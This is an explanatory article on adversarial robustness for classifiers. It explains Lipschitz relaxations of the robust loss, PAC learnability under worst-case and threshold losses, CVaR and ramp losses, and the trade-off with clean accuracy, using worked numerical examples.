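# Lipschitz relaxations of the robust loss: when they make robust learning possible, and what they cost in clean accuracy

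## Robust classification, learnability and the accuracy trade-off

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "frog" or "truck" to a photograph. Neural networks learn very accurate classifiers from labelled examples, but a change to an input too small for a person to notice can often make them give the wrong label. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. A classifier is adversarially robust if small changes to an input do not change its output, and robust learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train such classifiers. It has two long-standing problems. Training for the worst possible change can fail however much data there is, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Lipschitz relaxations of the robust loss are a family of softened training objectives that remove the learning failure. It is an open question whether they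 also reduce the loss of accuracy.

### Perturbations, accuracy and adversarial training

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, lets an attacker change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The set of all allowed changes is called the perturbation set, G. Even if only whole-number changes are allowed, most values have 17 options, so one photograph has up to 17^3,072 variants, too many to try them all.

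Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack algorithm has searched G for the most damaging change to each image. G includes leaving the image unchanged, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy also depends on how good the search is, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that robustness measured this way can fail under a stronger attack. A certificate instead proves that no allowed change alters the output, but certificates tend to understate how robust a classifier is.

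Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is on each example. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{g \in G} \ell(\theta;\, g(x),\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, g an allowed change and ℓ the loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, in practice, training alternates between using an attack to find a bad perturbation of each image and updating the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Repeating the attack at every update makes this much slower than ordinary training.

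### What it means to learn a class of classifiers

Learning theory studies how much data is needed for learning. Suppose the input is a body temperature and the label is +1 for fever and −1 for no fever. A threshold classifier outputs +1 above some cutoff and −1 below it, and the threshold classifiers for all possible cutoffs form a class. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier in the class with the lowest average loss on a sample. If the sample has readings of 36.5, 36.9 and 37.4 with label −1, and 38.1 and 39.0 with label +1, any cutoff between 37.4 and 38.1 is a valid choice.

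*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard definition of successful learning, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A class is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which, for every data distribution, the learner's error is within ε of the best error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. Both ε and δ are necessary. If one kind of input makes up 1% of cases, a sample of 100 misses it entirely with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, and the learner then has no information about its label. Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning* uses a similar two-point example to show that a learner cannot be expected to reach zero error.

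ERM is a sensible rule when the sample averages are close to the true averages for all classifiers in the class simultaneously, a property called uniform convergence. Closeness for every classifier matters because ERM selects whichever one looks best on the sample, and a single classifier that looks far better than it is can spoil the choice. Suppose every sample error is within ε/2 of the true error. Then the chosen classifier's true error is at most its sample error plus ε/2. Its sample error is no higher than that of the classifier with the lowest true error, which is at most that lowest true error plus ε/2. The chosen classifier's true error therefore exceeds the lowest in the class by at most ε.

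Uniform convergence depends on how flexible the class is. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single temperature either label, but they can never label the lower of two temperatures +1 and the higher one −1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which output +1 between two cutoffs, have VC dimension 2 because they can label any two distinct points in every way but cannot label three points +1, −1, +1 in order. For ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is equivalent to PAC learnability, to uniform convergence and to the success of ERM. The sample size needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension.

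A proper learner must output a member of the class it is compared against, so a proper learner for thresholds must return a threshold. An improper learner may return any classifier, such as an interval, as long as its error is close to that of the best threshold. ERM is always proper. In ordinary classification, requiring a proper learner doesn't reduce the set of learnable classes, because ERM learns every class that any method can learn.

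### Two difficulties with the worst case

The equivalence fails under the worst-case loss, which is 1 if any allowed perturbation fools the classifier and 0 otherwise. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss, whatever the sample size. Improper learners can still succeed on every class of finite VC dimension, but this is of limited help to practitioners, who mostly use proper learning: they fix a network architecture and minimise a training loss over its weights. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, make this point when they argue for restoring proper learnability.

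The other difficulty is that robust training can lower clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training amounts to showing the network extra, harder versions of its training data, and Tsipras and colleagues found that it improves clean accuracy when data is scarce, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they enlarged the training set, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than networks with ordinary training. The trade-off persists in later work, where Robey raised the weight on robustness in two common image networks and found that robustness rose and clean accuracy fell.

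Tsipras and colleagues also gave an explanation of the trade-off that does not depend on a shortage of data. Their artificial problem has one reliable feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and a large number d of weak features, each a noisy number whose average is shifted towards the correct label by a small amount η. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that does this is right more than 99% of the time once η is at least 3/√d. If an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, the averages of the weak features move to the wrong side, and the same classifier is right less than 1% of the time. Under this attack, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 99% has adversarial accuracy of at most 19% (0.95/0.05 times the 1% clean error), while a classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

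*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct label alternates in narrow stripes, and the attacker can move an input by the width of a stripe. The best clean classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs but fails on every input under attack. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time in both cases, and no classifier has a lower error under attack. The example is somewhat artificial, because the attacker can push an input into a stripe where the other label is correct. The paper's breakdown of error under attack is more useful. It splits this error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The paper's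 training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part and a weight that sets the balance.

Researchers are still discussing whether the trade-off is inherent. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, review earlier work by Nakkiran, who attributed the loss of accuracy to classes of classifiers that are too simple. They then prove, for classifiers of any shape and under conditions on the data, a bound on the distance between the robust decision boundary and the ideal clean one. This distance is at most proportional to the perturbation radius if the ideal boundary is smooth, and to the square root of the radius if it may have corners. The bound does not directly measure the share of misclassified images. According to a theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners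 for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), when each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, adversarial training raises clean error by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, outside one special case. The two results are compatible, since that fixed amount may depend on the perturbation size. More data will not always restore the lost accuracy, but the drop may be small when the perturbations are small.

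### Relaxed losses, and two things called "Lipschitz"

The worst-case loss counts an example as an error if even one allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argued in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that a few rare perturbations account for much of the clean accuracy lost in worst-case training, and proposed requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all. This requires a probability distribution μ over the perturbation set, such as the uniform distribution. The error share p of an example is the probability that the classifier is wrong on it after a random perturbation drawn from μ. Raman and colleagues use an equivalent quantity, the margin t = 1 − 2p, which is the true label times the average output over perturbations. It is 1 if the classifier is always right and −1 if it is always wrong.

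In the thermometer example, suppose the cutoff is 37.8, a patient with a fever has a reading of 37.9, and the perturbation is a uniform random error of up to 0.2 degrees in either direction. The reading drops below the cutoff when the error is below −0.1, which happens a quarter of the time, so p = 0.25 and t = 0.5. The worst-case loss is 1, and the average-case loss is p = 0.25.

A relaxed loss in the sense of Raman and colleagues is a function ℓ(t) of the margin. It is Lipschitz, after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if there is a constant L such that

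$$|\ell(t) - \ell(t')| \le L\,|t - t'|$$

for all margins t and t′. In plain terms, the loss has a steepest slope and never jumps. The average-case loss equals (1 − t)/2, so its L is 1/2. The worst-case loss leaps from 0 to 1 at the first failure, and no finite L covers a leap. Raman and colleagues proved that ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension under any Lipschitz loss, for every choice of G and μ.

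In this section, "Lipschitz" describes the loss, but a neighbouring literature uses it to describe the network. A Lipschitz network has an output score that cannot change quickly as the pixels change, which gives a guarantee for each image. If the score changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and an image scores 0.5, with the decision boundary at 0, no change smaller than 0.05 can flip the label. A Lipschitz loss is a scoring rule that the trainer picks, and it implies nothing about how sharply the network's output changes with its input. In the theorem of Raman and colleagues, the classifiers output only −1 or +1, so their output jumps at every decision boundary and they are not Lipschitz networks. TRADES is closer to the network sense because its robustness term pushes the outputs on an image and its perturbed copy together. Morris and colleagues use the word in a third way, for the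 shape of the ideal boundary.

### The open question

Raman and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their relaxations can "mitigate the tradeoff" between adversarial robustness and high clean accuracy. Their theorem does not settle it, because it compares the learned classifier with the best one in the class as measured by the relaxed loss, and this comparison does not include clean accuracy.

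To ease the trade-off, a Lipschitz loss would have to produce higher clean accuracy than adversarial training at the same level of robustness, or more robustness at the same clean accuracy. High clean accuracy alone would not be enough, because the average-case loss is also Lipschitz, and Robey and colleagues note that training on randomly perturbed data does not make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations. The loss should also be compared with relaxed losses that are not Lipschitz, since any gain might come from tolerating rare failures rather than from the bounded slope. A theoretical answer would need either a bound on the clean error of any classifier that minimises the relaxed loss, or an example in which every such classifier loses clean accuracy.

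Whether two classifiers have "the same level of robustness" depends heavily on how robustness is measured, as a problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed shows. With 10,000 weak features, a lean of 0.03 and an attacker's limit of 0.06, a random perturbation within the limit changes the average of the features by only about 0.0003, because independent shifts cancel. The averaging classifier has clean accuracy above 99% and is right on practically all random perturbations of nearly every input, so its relaxed loss is close to zero. A deliberate attack still reduces its accuracy to below 1%. The result also depends on μ, the distribution of perturbations. If μ shifts all the features up together half the time and down together the other half, the averaging classifier fails on about half of all perturbations, and under the average-case loss it does far worse than the single reliable feature.

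## Choosing a relaxed loss: how heavily to penalise rare failures

A relaxed loss draws perturbations from the set G according to the distribution μ, then converts the share on which the classifier fails into a penalty. The choice of penalty determines whether a classifier that fails on one perturbation in a hundred receives a small loss or a large one.

### The lazy adversary

Raman and colleagues replace the worst-case adversary, who searches all of G for the most damaging perturbation, with a "lazy adversary", who picks G and μ beforehand and draws one perturbation from μ for each example. The error share p is the probability that the classifier errs on the perturbed example. Any function ℓ of the margin t = 1 − 2p defines a loss, and the learner minimises the average of ℓ(t) over the training sample.

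G can include rotations, crops and changes of lighting as well as small changes in pixel values. Each g is a function, so it can perturb each input differently.

### Five losses, three shapes

Raman and colleagues name five members of the family. The last column of this table gives each member's Lipschitz constant L, its steepest slope over the possible margins.

| Loss | As a function of t | As a function of p | Steepest slope for t in [−1, 1] |
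|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | (1 − t)/2 | p | 1/2 |
| Hinge | 1 − t | 2p | 1 |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | 4p² | 4 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | e^(2p − 1) | e ≈ 2.72 |
| Ramp | min((1 − t)/(2ρ), 1) | min(p/ρ, 1) | 1/(2ρ) |

The margin always lies in [−1, 1], so the squared and exponential losses both have a finite Lipschitz constant L, even though their slopes are unbounded outside that interval.

Training with the hinge loss on the margin is the same as training on random perturbations, so the hinge loss adds nothing to the list. In its usual form, max(0, 1 − t), it is flat for scores above 1 and a straight line below. A margin cannot exceed 1, so only the straight part applies, and that part is twice the average-case loss. Doubling a loss does not change which classifier minimises it.

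For the same reason, the other losses are easier to compare on a common scale. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its minimiser either, so we can shift and rescale each one to equal 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. The squared loss becomes p² and the exponential loss becomes (e^(2p) − 1)/(e² − 1). The ramp loss already has this scale. The table also includes the threshold and worst-case losses for comparison, although they are not Lipschitz.

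| Loss, on a common scale | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.27 |
| Average-case and hinge | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When one perturbation in a hundred fools the classifier, the ramp loss is ten times the average-case loss and the squared loss is a hundredth of it. On the common scale, the average-case loss is the straight line between the endpoints of the curves. Concave losses lie above this line, between the average and the worst case. The squared and exponential losses are convex and lie below it, so they penalise rare failures less than training on random perturbations does.

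Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, have the same average-case loss of 0.1. A fails on 10% of the perturbations of every image, while B fails on all perturbations of one image in ten and on none of the perturbations of the others. The squared loss is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B, so minimising it selects A, although an attacker can fool A on every image. The ramp loss with ρ = 0.1 equals the worst-case loss for both classifiers, 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so minimising it selects B.

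A drawback of the ramp loss is that it is flat once p exceeds ρ, so reducing an example's failure rate from 100% to 90% does not lower it, while the squared loss falls by 0.19. A learner that minimises the ramp loss can therefore ignore difficult examples and use the flexibility of the class on examples that it can make almost fully robust.

A Lipschitz loss therefore need not reward robustness. The theorem of Raman and colleagues requires only that the loss have a bounded slope, and ℓ(t) = (1 + t)/2 meets this condition with L = 1/2. But that loss is lowest for a classifier that is always wrong, so ERM would learn to be wrong as often as the class allows. L also doesn't determine how heavily a loss penalises rare failures, which depends on its slope near t = 1. The squared loss and the ramp with ρ = 1/8 both have L = 4, but the squared loss is steepest at t = −1, where the classifier fails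 on every perturbation, and has zero slope at t = 1, whereas the ramp is steepest next to t = 1, where failures are rare.

### The ramp loss as an average over the worst perturbations

The ramp loss can also be described using conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level ρ is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of outcomes, such as the worst 10% of days for a portfolio. Here the outcomes are perturbations, and each has a loss of 0 or 1.

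Suppose there are 100 equally likely perturbations and ρ is 0.1, so the CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10. If the classifier fails on 4 perturbations, the worst 10 include all 4 failures and their average loss is 0.4. If it fails on 25, the worst 10 are all failures and the average is 1. In general, if the classifier fails on a fraction p of perturbations, failures make up a fraction p/ρ of the worst group until they fill it, so the CVaR of the 0–1 loss is min(p/ρ, 1), which is the ramp loss.

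A common definition of CVaR gives the wrong answer for this case. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) first defines it as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the value at risk (VaR), the cutoff that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. With 4 failures in 100 and ρ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0. Every perturbation has a loss of at least 0, so the conditional average is 0.04 and not 0.4. The same paper gives a second formula, which also holds for losses that jump:

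$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(Z) = \inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Z is the loss on a random perturbation, and (Z − α)₊ is the amount by which Z exceeds α, or 0 if it doesn't. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to prove the link with the ramp. For a 0–1 loss with mean p, the expression in braces is piecewise linear in α, with corners at α = 0 and α = 1. It falls left of 0 and rises right of 1, so it is smallest at one of the corners. Its value is p/ρ at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1, and the smaller of the two is the ramp loss.

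The VaR of the 0–1 loss is 0 if p is at most ρ and 1 otherwise. This is the threshold loss, under which proper learners can fail even on a class of VC dimension 1. Bungert and colleagues describe the ramp as the smallest concave function that lies above the threshold loss. Robey and colleagues, who introduced the threshold loss, call CVaR the tightest convex upper bound on VaR. These statements are compatible because the ramp is concave in the error share p, while CVaR is convex in the list of losses on the individual perturbations. Robey and colleagues write CVaR₀.₉₅ for the average over the worst 5%, which corresponds to ρ = 0.05 in the formula above.

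Through CVaR, the ramp loss also corresponds to an adversary between the lazy one and the exhaustive one. This adversary still draws perturbations at random but may first make any of them up to 1/ρ times as likely as under μ. Its best strategy is to make failures as likely as this limit allows, which turns a failure probability of p into min(p/ρ, 1). With ρ = 1, the adversary can change nothing, so the ramp loss is the average-case loss. As ρ shrinks, the adversary can concentrate on rarer failures.

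Concave losses can also favour simpler decision boundaries, as Bungert and colleagues illustrate with two data points of opposite labels whose perturbation sets overlap. They set the tolerance at 0.9 times the share of each perturbation set that lies in the overlap. Under the threshold loss, any classifier that gives each label between 40% and 60% of the overlap has zero loss, even if it cuts the overlap into arbitrarily fine stripes. Under the ramp loss, an even split gives each point a loss of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, or 1.11 in total, while giving the whole overlap to one label yields a total loss of 1, so the ramp favours the simpler boundary. For concave losses, Bungert and colleagues also prove that a best classifier exists when the learner may choose any measurable decision region. They have no such proof for the threshold loss.

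### Norms and tilted averages

Researchers have proposed two other routes from the average to the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, take the L^q norm of the loss over perturbations:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\big[\ell(g(x),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and for smooth losses it approaches the worst case as q grows. Rice and colleagues argue that people probably want something in between. A worst-case measure can give too much weight to regions of G so small that a random draw never lands there, while an average can give too little weight to regions that are small but not negligible. With Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, the worst case isn't meaningful, because the most damaging perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the original image.

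For the 0–1 loss, the L^q norm is p^(1/q), a concave function that penalises rare failures heavily. With q = 10, a failure share of 1% gives a loss of 0.63. For q above 1, the slope is infinite at p = 0, so the loss is not a Lipschitz function of the margin and the theorem of Raman and colleagues does not apply. The theorem does apply if the curve is flattened below p = ε^q, which changes the loss by at most ε and makes the slope finite, so ERM still learns in principle. For q = 10 and ε = 0.1, however, the maximum slope is about 50 million, compared with 5 for the ramp with ρ = 0.1.

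The norm is also hard to compute, which is Robey and colleagues' main objection to it. When q is large, rare perturbations with a high loss dominate the average, and random sampling seldom finds them. Rice and colleagues instead draw samples from a sequence of distributions that increasingly favour high-loss perturbations, and take the geometric mean of the losses. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with q = 1,000, their method gave an estimate of 4.99, while plain sampling with 500 draws gave 1.22. The higher estimate is better because both methods tend to miss the worst regions. An attack algorithm found an average loss of 18.1, so even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case. Rice and colleagues' method improved training on MNIST, but they found that it needed too much computation to train well on CIFAR-10.

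The other route is the tilted loss, also called the log-sum-exp loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, developed it for averaging over training examples, to control how much outliers matter, and left adversarial robustness to future work. Robey and colleagues write the version that averages over perturbations, with a tilt τ:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\Big[e^{\tau\,\ell(g(x),y)}\Big]$$

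A tilt τ near 0 gives the average loss over perturbations, and a very large tilt approaches the maximum. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients for each perturbation, with weights proportional to e^(τℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that perturbation. With the 0–1 loss and τ = 5, a perturbation that the model misclassifies therefore gets about 148 times the weight of one it classifies correctly.

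For the 0–1 loss, the tilted loss is (1/τ) log(1 + p(e^τ − 1)). It is concave in p and rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. Its steepest slope in the margin is L = (e^τ − 1)/(2τ), so it belongs to the Lipschitz family for any finite positive tilt τ. L rises from about 15 at τ = 5 to about 1,100 at τ = 10. At τ = 5, the loss is 0.18, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.86 at the four error shares in the table above, which makes it stricter than the ramp with ρ = 0.1 at p = 0.01 and more lenient at the other three.

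Robey and colleagues object that the gradient becomes unstable for large tilts when training deep networks. The exponential weights may be the reason. If τ is 10 and two sampled perturbations have losses of 1 and 2, the second has about 22,000 times the weight of the first, so the gradient can change sharply when the next sample brings a different worst perturbation. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) show in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that tilting doesn't raise the bound on the size of the gradient, but the bound on how fast the gradient can change grows in proportion to the tilt. They prove the second result for strongly convex losses, which excludes deep networks, so it is only suggestive there. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) also warns of numerical errors when the log-sum-exp formula gets close to the worst case, and offers a more stable alternative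 that needs an additional one-dimensional minimisation.

For both routes, Robey and colleagues see no clear relationship between the parameter (q or τ) and the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes the parameter hard to choose. Robey later repeated the point. This objection is too harsh for the 0–1 loss, because the formulas above convert any q or τ into a penalty for each error share. It is fairer for the losses that practitioners use in training, which have no upper limit and whose scale changes the effect of τ. Li and colleagues tried eight tilts between 0.1 and 200 in their experiments on fairness and generalisation. The tolerance ρ is easier to interpret, but Robey and colleagues still chose it by cross-validation, as they did for q and the tilt.

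Researchers have not settled on one of these weightings. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, identifies only a few training methods designed to improve it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) adds another, which starts from adversarial training and gives less weight to the most extreme perturbations. Models trained this way are more robust to random perturbations than models trained with unweighted adversarial training, but somewhat less robust to attacks.

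### Choosing the tolerance and the perturbation distribution

The tolerance ρ means different things in the threshold and ramp losses. The threshold loss is zero as long as an example fails on at most a share ρ of perturbations. The ramp loss rises with the share of failures and reaches 1 at ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, an example that fails on 5% of perturbations already has a loss of 0.5. If even rare failures are serious, ρ should be small, and Robey and colleagues are mostly interested in values close to zero.

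Smaller values of ρ, however, make the loss steeper, which requires more data. L is 5 at ρ = 0.1 and 50 at ρ = 0.01. The loss also becomes harder to estimate. If an example fails on 1% of perturbations, 20 random draws contain no failure 82% of the time, and the estimated loss is then 0 even though the true ramp loss at ρ = 0.01 is 1. Bungert and colleagues also report that the training algorithms have trouble with very small tolerances. A reasonable lower limit for ρ is the smallest value at which the available number of draws can estimate the loss reliably.

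For μ, the usual choice is the uniform distribution over the allowed changes. It is easy to sample, needs no model of the attacker, and makes p the share of the perturbation set on which the classifier fails. Its weakness is that random changes can cancel out, as in the weak-feature problem of Tsipras and colleagues, so random draws look nothing like an attack. How much this matters depends on G, as results from Rice and colleagues show. With q = 1,000, their plain-sampling estimate is practically the largest loss among the 500 draws. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this was 1.2 under small pixel changes, against 18.1 for the attack. Under flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, it was 3.9, against a worst loss of 5.6. That worst loss is only the highest they found by sampling, so the true gap is probably larger. Still, a relaxed loss is likely to be a better guide to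 the worst case when a few numbers describe the perturbation, as with rotations, than when every pixel can change separately.

Uniform distributions can also miss single points that matter. Bungert and colleagues construct an example on a line, with 40% of the data at a point x₁ and 20% at a point x₂ within reach of x₁, both with label 0, and 40% at a more distant point x₃ with label 1. One classifier gives label 1 to everything within reach of x₃ and to the single point x₂. Under uniform perturbations it loses only x₂, and its loss of 0.2 is the lowest possible even as ρ goes to 0. But an attacker can also move x₁ onto x₂, so the worst-case loss is 0.6. Bungert and colleagues suggest drawing half the perturbations uniformly and half from the data within reach. For x₁, this gives x₂ a probability of 1/6, and a ramp with ρ = 0.1 then counts x₁ as lost.

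For photographs, the perturbation set rarely contains another training image, so the second half of this mixture is usually just the unaltered image. The uniform distribution gives the unaltered image a probability of zero, so a classifier that gets only this image wrong has a loss of 0. If μ instead gives it a probability w of at least ρ, any clean error makes p at least ρ and the ramp loss equal to 1. The average ramp loss is then an upper bound on the clean error. With w = 1/2, however, the uniform draws count only half as much, so keeping the same strictness towards them means halving ρ, which doubles L.

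## Checking whether training can succeed: why worst-case and threshold losses can fail

A loss can penalise the right mistakes and still be a poor training objective. ERM is reliable when uniform convergence holds for the loss. A test from learning theory for this property compares the variety of labels a class can produce with the variety of losses.

### Counting loss patterns

The worst-case and threshold losses are always 0 or 1, so each classifier's losses on ten labelled examples form a pattern of ten 0s and 1s. The loss class contains the loss function of each classifier, and its VC dimension is the largest number of examples on which these functions produce every possible pattern. If the VC dimension is finite, uniform convergence holds, and the sample size ERM needs grows in proportion to it. A loss passes the test if its loss class has a finite VC dimension whenever the class of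 classifiers does.

Ordinary classification error passes this check. An example's loss is 1 exactly when the output differs from the label, so each loss pattern is an output pattern with some entries flipped, and the loss class has the same VC dimension as the hypothesis class.

The worst-case loss causes no trouble for some classes, such as the thermometer cutoffs. If readings can be off by up to 0.2 degrees, a feverish patient with a reading of 38.1 has a loss of 1 when the cutoff is above 37.9. A healthy patient with a reading of 37.4 has a loss of 1 when the cutoff is 37.6 or lower. No cutoff gives both patients a loss of 1, so one of the four loss patterns never occurs. Every other pair also lacks at least one pattern, so the loss class has VC dimension 1, like the cutoffs.

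Perturbations can even make a complicated class simple. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all possible binary classifiers, which has infinite VC dimension, and an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant classifiers can avoid a loss of 1. If one of them has zero loss, a single example identifies it.

Passing the test guarantees ERM works, but failing it does not prove learning is impossible, because another rule may succeed where uniform convergence fails. An impossibility proof has to show that the loss patterns are too varied and then rule out every learner.

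### The worst-case loss

Montasser and colleagues found a class that is as simple as the thermometer cutoffs but has arbitrarily varied loss patterns. They use a common perturbation set, a ball of fixed radius around each input. They place m inputs, called centres, far enough apart that their balls do not overlap, and label them all +1. For each of the 2^m subsets of the centres, they define one classifier, which outputs −1 at a single point in the ball around each centre in the subset and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point, and none outputs −1 at a centre.

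Each classifier has a worst-case loss of 1 on the centres in its subset and 0 on the others, so all 2^m loss patterns occur. The VC dimension of the class is still at most 1, however large m is, because no two inputs receive all four combinations of labels. If two inputs are bad points of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are bad points of different classifiers, no classifier labels both of them −1. An input that is not a bad point of any classifier always has the label +1.

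All of these classifiers label every centre correctly, so they have perfect clean accuracy on this data. They differ only in which centres an attacker can exploit.

Montasser and colleagues used this construction to build the class on which every proper learner fails under the worst-case loss, even when some classifier in the class has zero loss. ERM on a substitute loss fails too. The proof uses a counting argument that also applies to the threshold loss, so it appears below with that loss.

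### How a majority vote escapes

The construction also shows why improper learners can succeed. No two classifiers share a bad point, so at most one is wrong at any perturbed input. A majority vote of any three therefore outputs +1 everywhere and has zero worst-case loss. In the version of the class on which proper learners fail, every classifier has some bad points, so a proper learner cannot return this rule.

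Montasser and colleagues used voting to build a learner for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner runs ERM with the worst-case loss, known as robust ERM, on many small subsets of the sample. It then applies boosting to perturbed copies of the training examples, repeatedly giving more weight to the copies that earlier classifiers got wrong. If some classifier in the class has zero worst-case loss, the boosted vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example. The learner then discards most of the voters, so that the vote depends on only a few training examples. If this smaller vote had a high error, it would be unlikely to be right on all the other examples, which gives a bound on its error.

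In the 2019 result, the sample size this learner needs grows roughly with the product of the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers for which the inputs can produce every combination of outputs. The dual VC dimension is about d for linear classifiers, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10, so the sample size can be exponential in d. The learner also needs on the order of m^d runs of robust ERM on a sample of size m, which is 10^30 runs for 1,000 examples and d = 10.

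The bound on sample size stood for several years, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still describes the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension. In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* replaced boosting with bagging, a much simpler method that draws random samples from the training set, runs robust ERM on each separately and takes a majority vote. The sample size is now linear in the VC dimension d when some classifier in the class has zero loss. The number of runs is proportional to the dual VC dimension, and they can go in parallel because they are independent.

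Bagging works because an attacker must fool at least half of the voting classifiers with the same perturbation, which is harder than fooling a single classifier. Montasser proves that, for a typical example, even the most damaging perturbation fools only a small share of the classifiers that robust ERM produces from different samples.

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, showed that improper learners need at most a constant factor more data under the worst-case loss than under ordinary classification error. This holds for every perturbation set, even when no classifier in the class has zero loss. Their method runs robust ERM on random subsets that include each training example with probability 1/2.

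When the loss is zero, they leave out each example in turn, train a classifier on every subset of the rest and take a majority vote. If an attacker can fool the vote on the omitted example, some perturbation z fools at least half of the classifiers. A classifier whose training subset had included the example would be right at z, because robust ERM fits its training subset perfectly. So an error at z means that the subset did not contain the example. If the attacker could fool the vote on many omitted examples, the classifiers would need more distinct error patterns on those perturbations than a class of VC dimension d can produce. The vote therefore fails on at most 60d examples, however large the sample is. With d = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is at most 60, or 0.6%.

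The computation required is still large. The exact form of Hanneke and Shaeiri's method averages over all 2^m subsets. Montasser also proves that for some classes, no learner that accesses the class only through robust ERM can succeed with fewer runs than the dual VC dimension, even with unlimited data. With one run too few, its error can exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In ordinary classification, three runs of ERM are enough for an optimal vote. Each run of robust ERM corresponds to a full round of adversarial training, and anyone who uses the vote has to store and run every network in it. The reason to use a relaxed loss that a proper learner can handle is now to avoid this computation and storage, rather than to make up for a shortage of data.

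### The threshold loss

The threshold loss can fail in the same way as the worst-case loss, even though it ignores the failures in Montasser and colleagues' class. Each classifier in that class fails at just one point in a ball, and a single point has zero probability under the uniform distribution. But Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* that for every tolerance ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the threshold loss. Their proof uses uniform random shifts within an ℓp ball. These balls include the ordinary round ball and the cube-shaped limits common for images.

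The construction uses a tolerance of ρ = 0.1 and two centres, c₁ and c₂, both labelled +1. Every classifier outputs −1 on a region covering 10% of the ball around each centre, so it already fails on 10% of the perturbations. The threshold loss is still 0, because it becomes 1 only when the error share exceeds 10%. Each ball also contains two "switch" regions, each covering 1% of the ball and belonging to a single classifier. Four classifiers, A to D, then cover the four possibilities.

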